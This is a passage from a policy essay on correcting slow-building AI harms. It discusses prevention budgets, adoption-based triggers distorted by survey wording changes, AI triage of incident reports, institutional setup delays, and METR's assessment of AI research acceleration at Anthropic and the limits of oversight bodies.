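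Events in 2026 only partly fit his account. Mother Jones notes that METR published its report on Anthropic's accelerating research while the midterm elections dominated the news. At OpenAI, however, documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and the growth sped up after the Hugging Face break-in. A visible crisis can therefore lead more people to work on prevention, though probably of the same kind of crisis.

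Sahoo would give prevention its own budget, which politicians could change only by a supermajority. The US Federal Reserve already has similar protection, because it funds itself from its own income and Congress can't divert its staff through the annual budget. Voters also have less control over a body funded this way.

Automatic triggers are another possible answer, since they don't rely on anyone paying attention at the right time. But they need a stable measure, and the official measure of AI adoption changed twice in a year, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. In November the Bureau started asking about any business function, and by February the figure was around 30%. A rule set to take effect when a quarter of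 large firms used AI would have done so largely because of the new wording.

In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The figure for all firms fell only slightly this time, from 24.6% to 24.2%. To protect a trigger from changes in wording, the Bureau could ask half its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months.

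### Can weak institutions do the correcting?

All these replies depend on institutions that can carry them out. In the OECD's survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Chatbots arrived too late to explain much of that rise. California's Office of Emergency Services was already late with its disaster reviews before it received any AI incident reports.

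Model 2 began with an undamaged society. If it began with 40 units of damage, the total would cross the danger line in year 11 instead of year 16. A trigger at 50 units would still leave nine years to respond, but it would go off in year 2, so officials would have to set it up almost immediately.

AI could help a small staff monitor more, but its abilities are uneven. For METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. These results suggest that AI is better at watching for a known fault than at working out what to watch for, which is often necessary for detecting slow harm.

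Sorting incident reports is a more promising use of AI. In the earlier example, an office received 10,000 reports, of which 100 were important, and had time for 4,375 full reviews. Suppose an AI system selects 2,000 reports that include 90 of the important ones. Staff can read all of these and still check 2,375 of the 8,000 it rejected. They would find only about three of the ten important reports it missed, but they could estimate how often it misses them. If the office dismissed those reviewers to save money, it could not tell when the system got worse.

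### When the measures fail

The measures fail if setting them up takes longer than the time available. Suppose a harm becomes irreversible in five years. An institution that needs 23 months to set up and two years for each feedback cycle can complete one cycle if it starts immediately, but none if it starts two years late. The best response is to start early, because setup is a large part of the delay and an office that begins by studying the wrong harm can switch to another faster than a government can create a new office. But if Christiano's six-month warning were right, no measure that needed a new law would be ready. Only existing powers and voluntary halts, such as OpenAI's 11-day pause, could be used in time.

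These measures also fail without a usable signal. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI had sped up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, 23 months would bring as much progress as two and a half to nearly six years at the old pace.

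Outsiders can't narrow this range because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. But the redactions make it harder to resolve a dispute about what caused the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, while Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think greater spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The cause matters because acceleration driven mainly by AI may reinforce itself, while acceleration driven mainly by spending may slow when spending does. More access might not fully settle the dispute, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant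 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Finally, the measures fail if nobody who receives the signal has the power to act on it. METR can publish its conclusions and disclose that Anthropic removed evidence, but it can't order the company to release that evidence or delay a model, and even its access depends on company policy. A state agency with shutdown powers but no access wouldn't know when to use them. The verification scheme proposed in California would give the state both access and shutdown powers.
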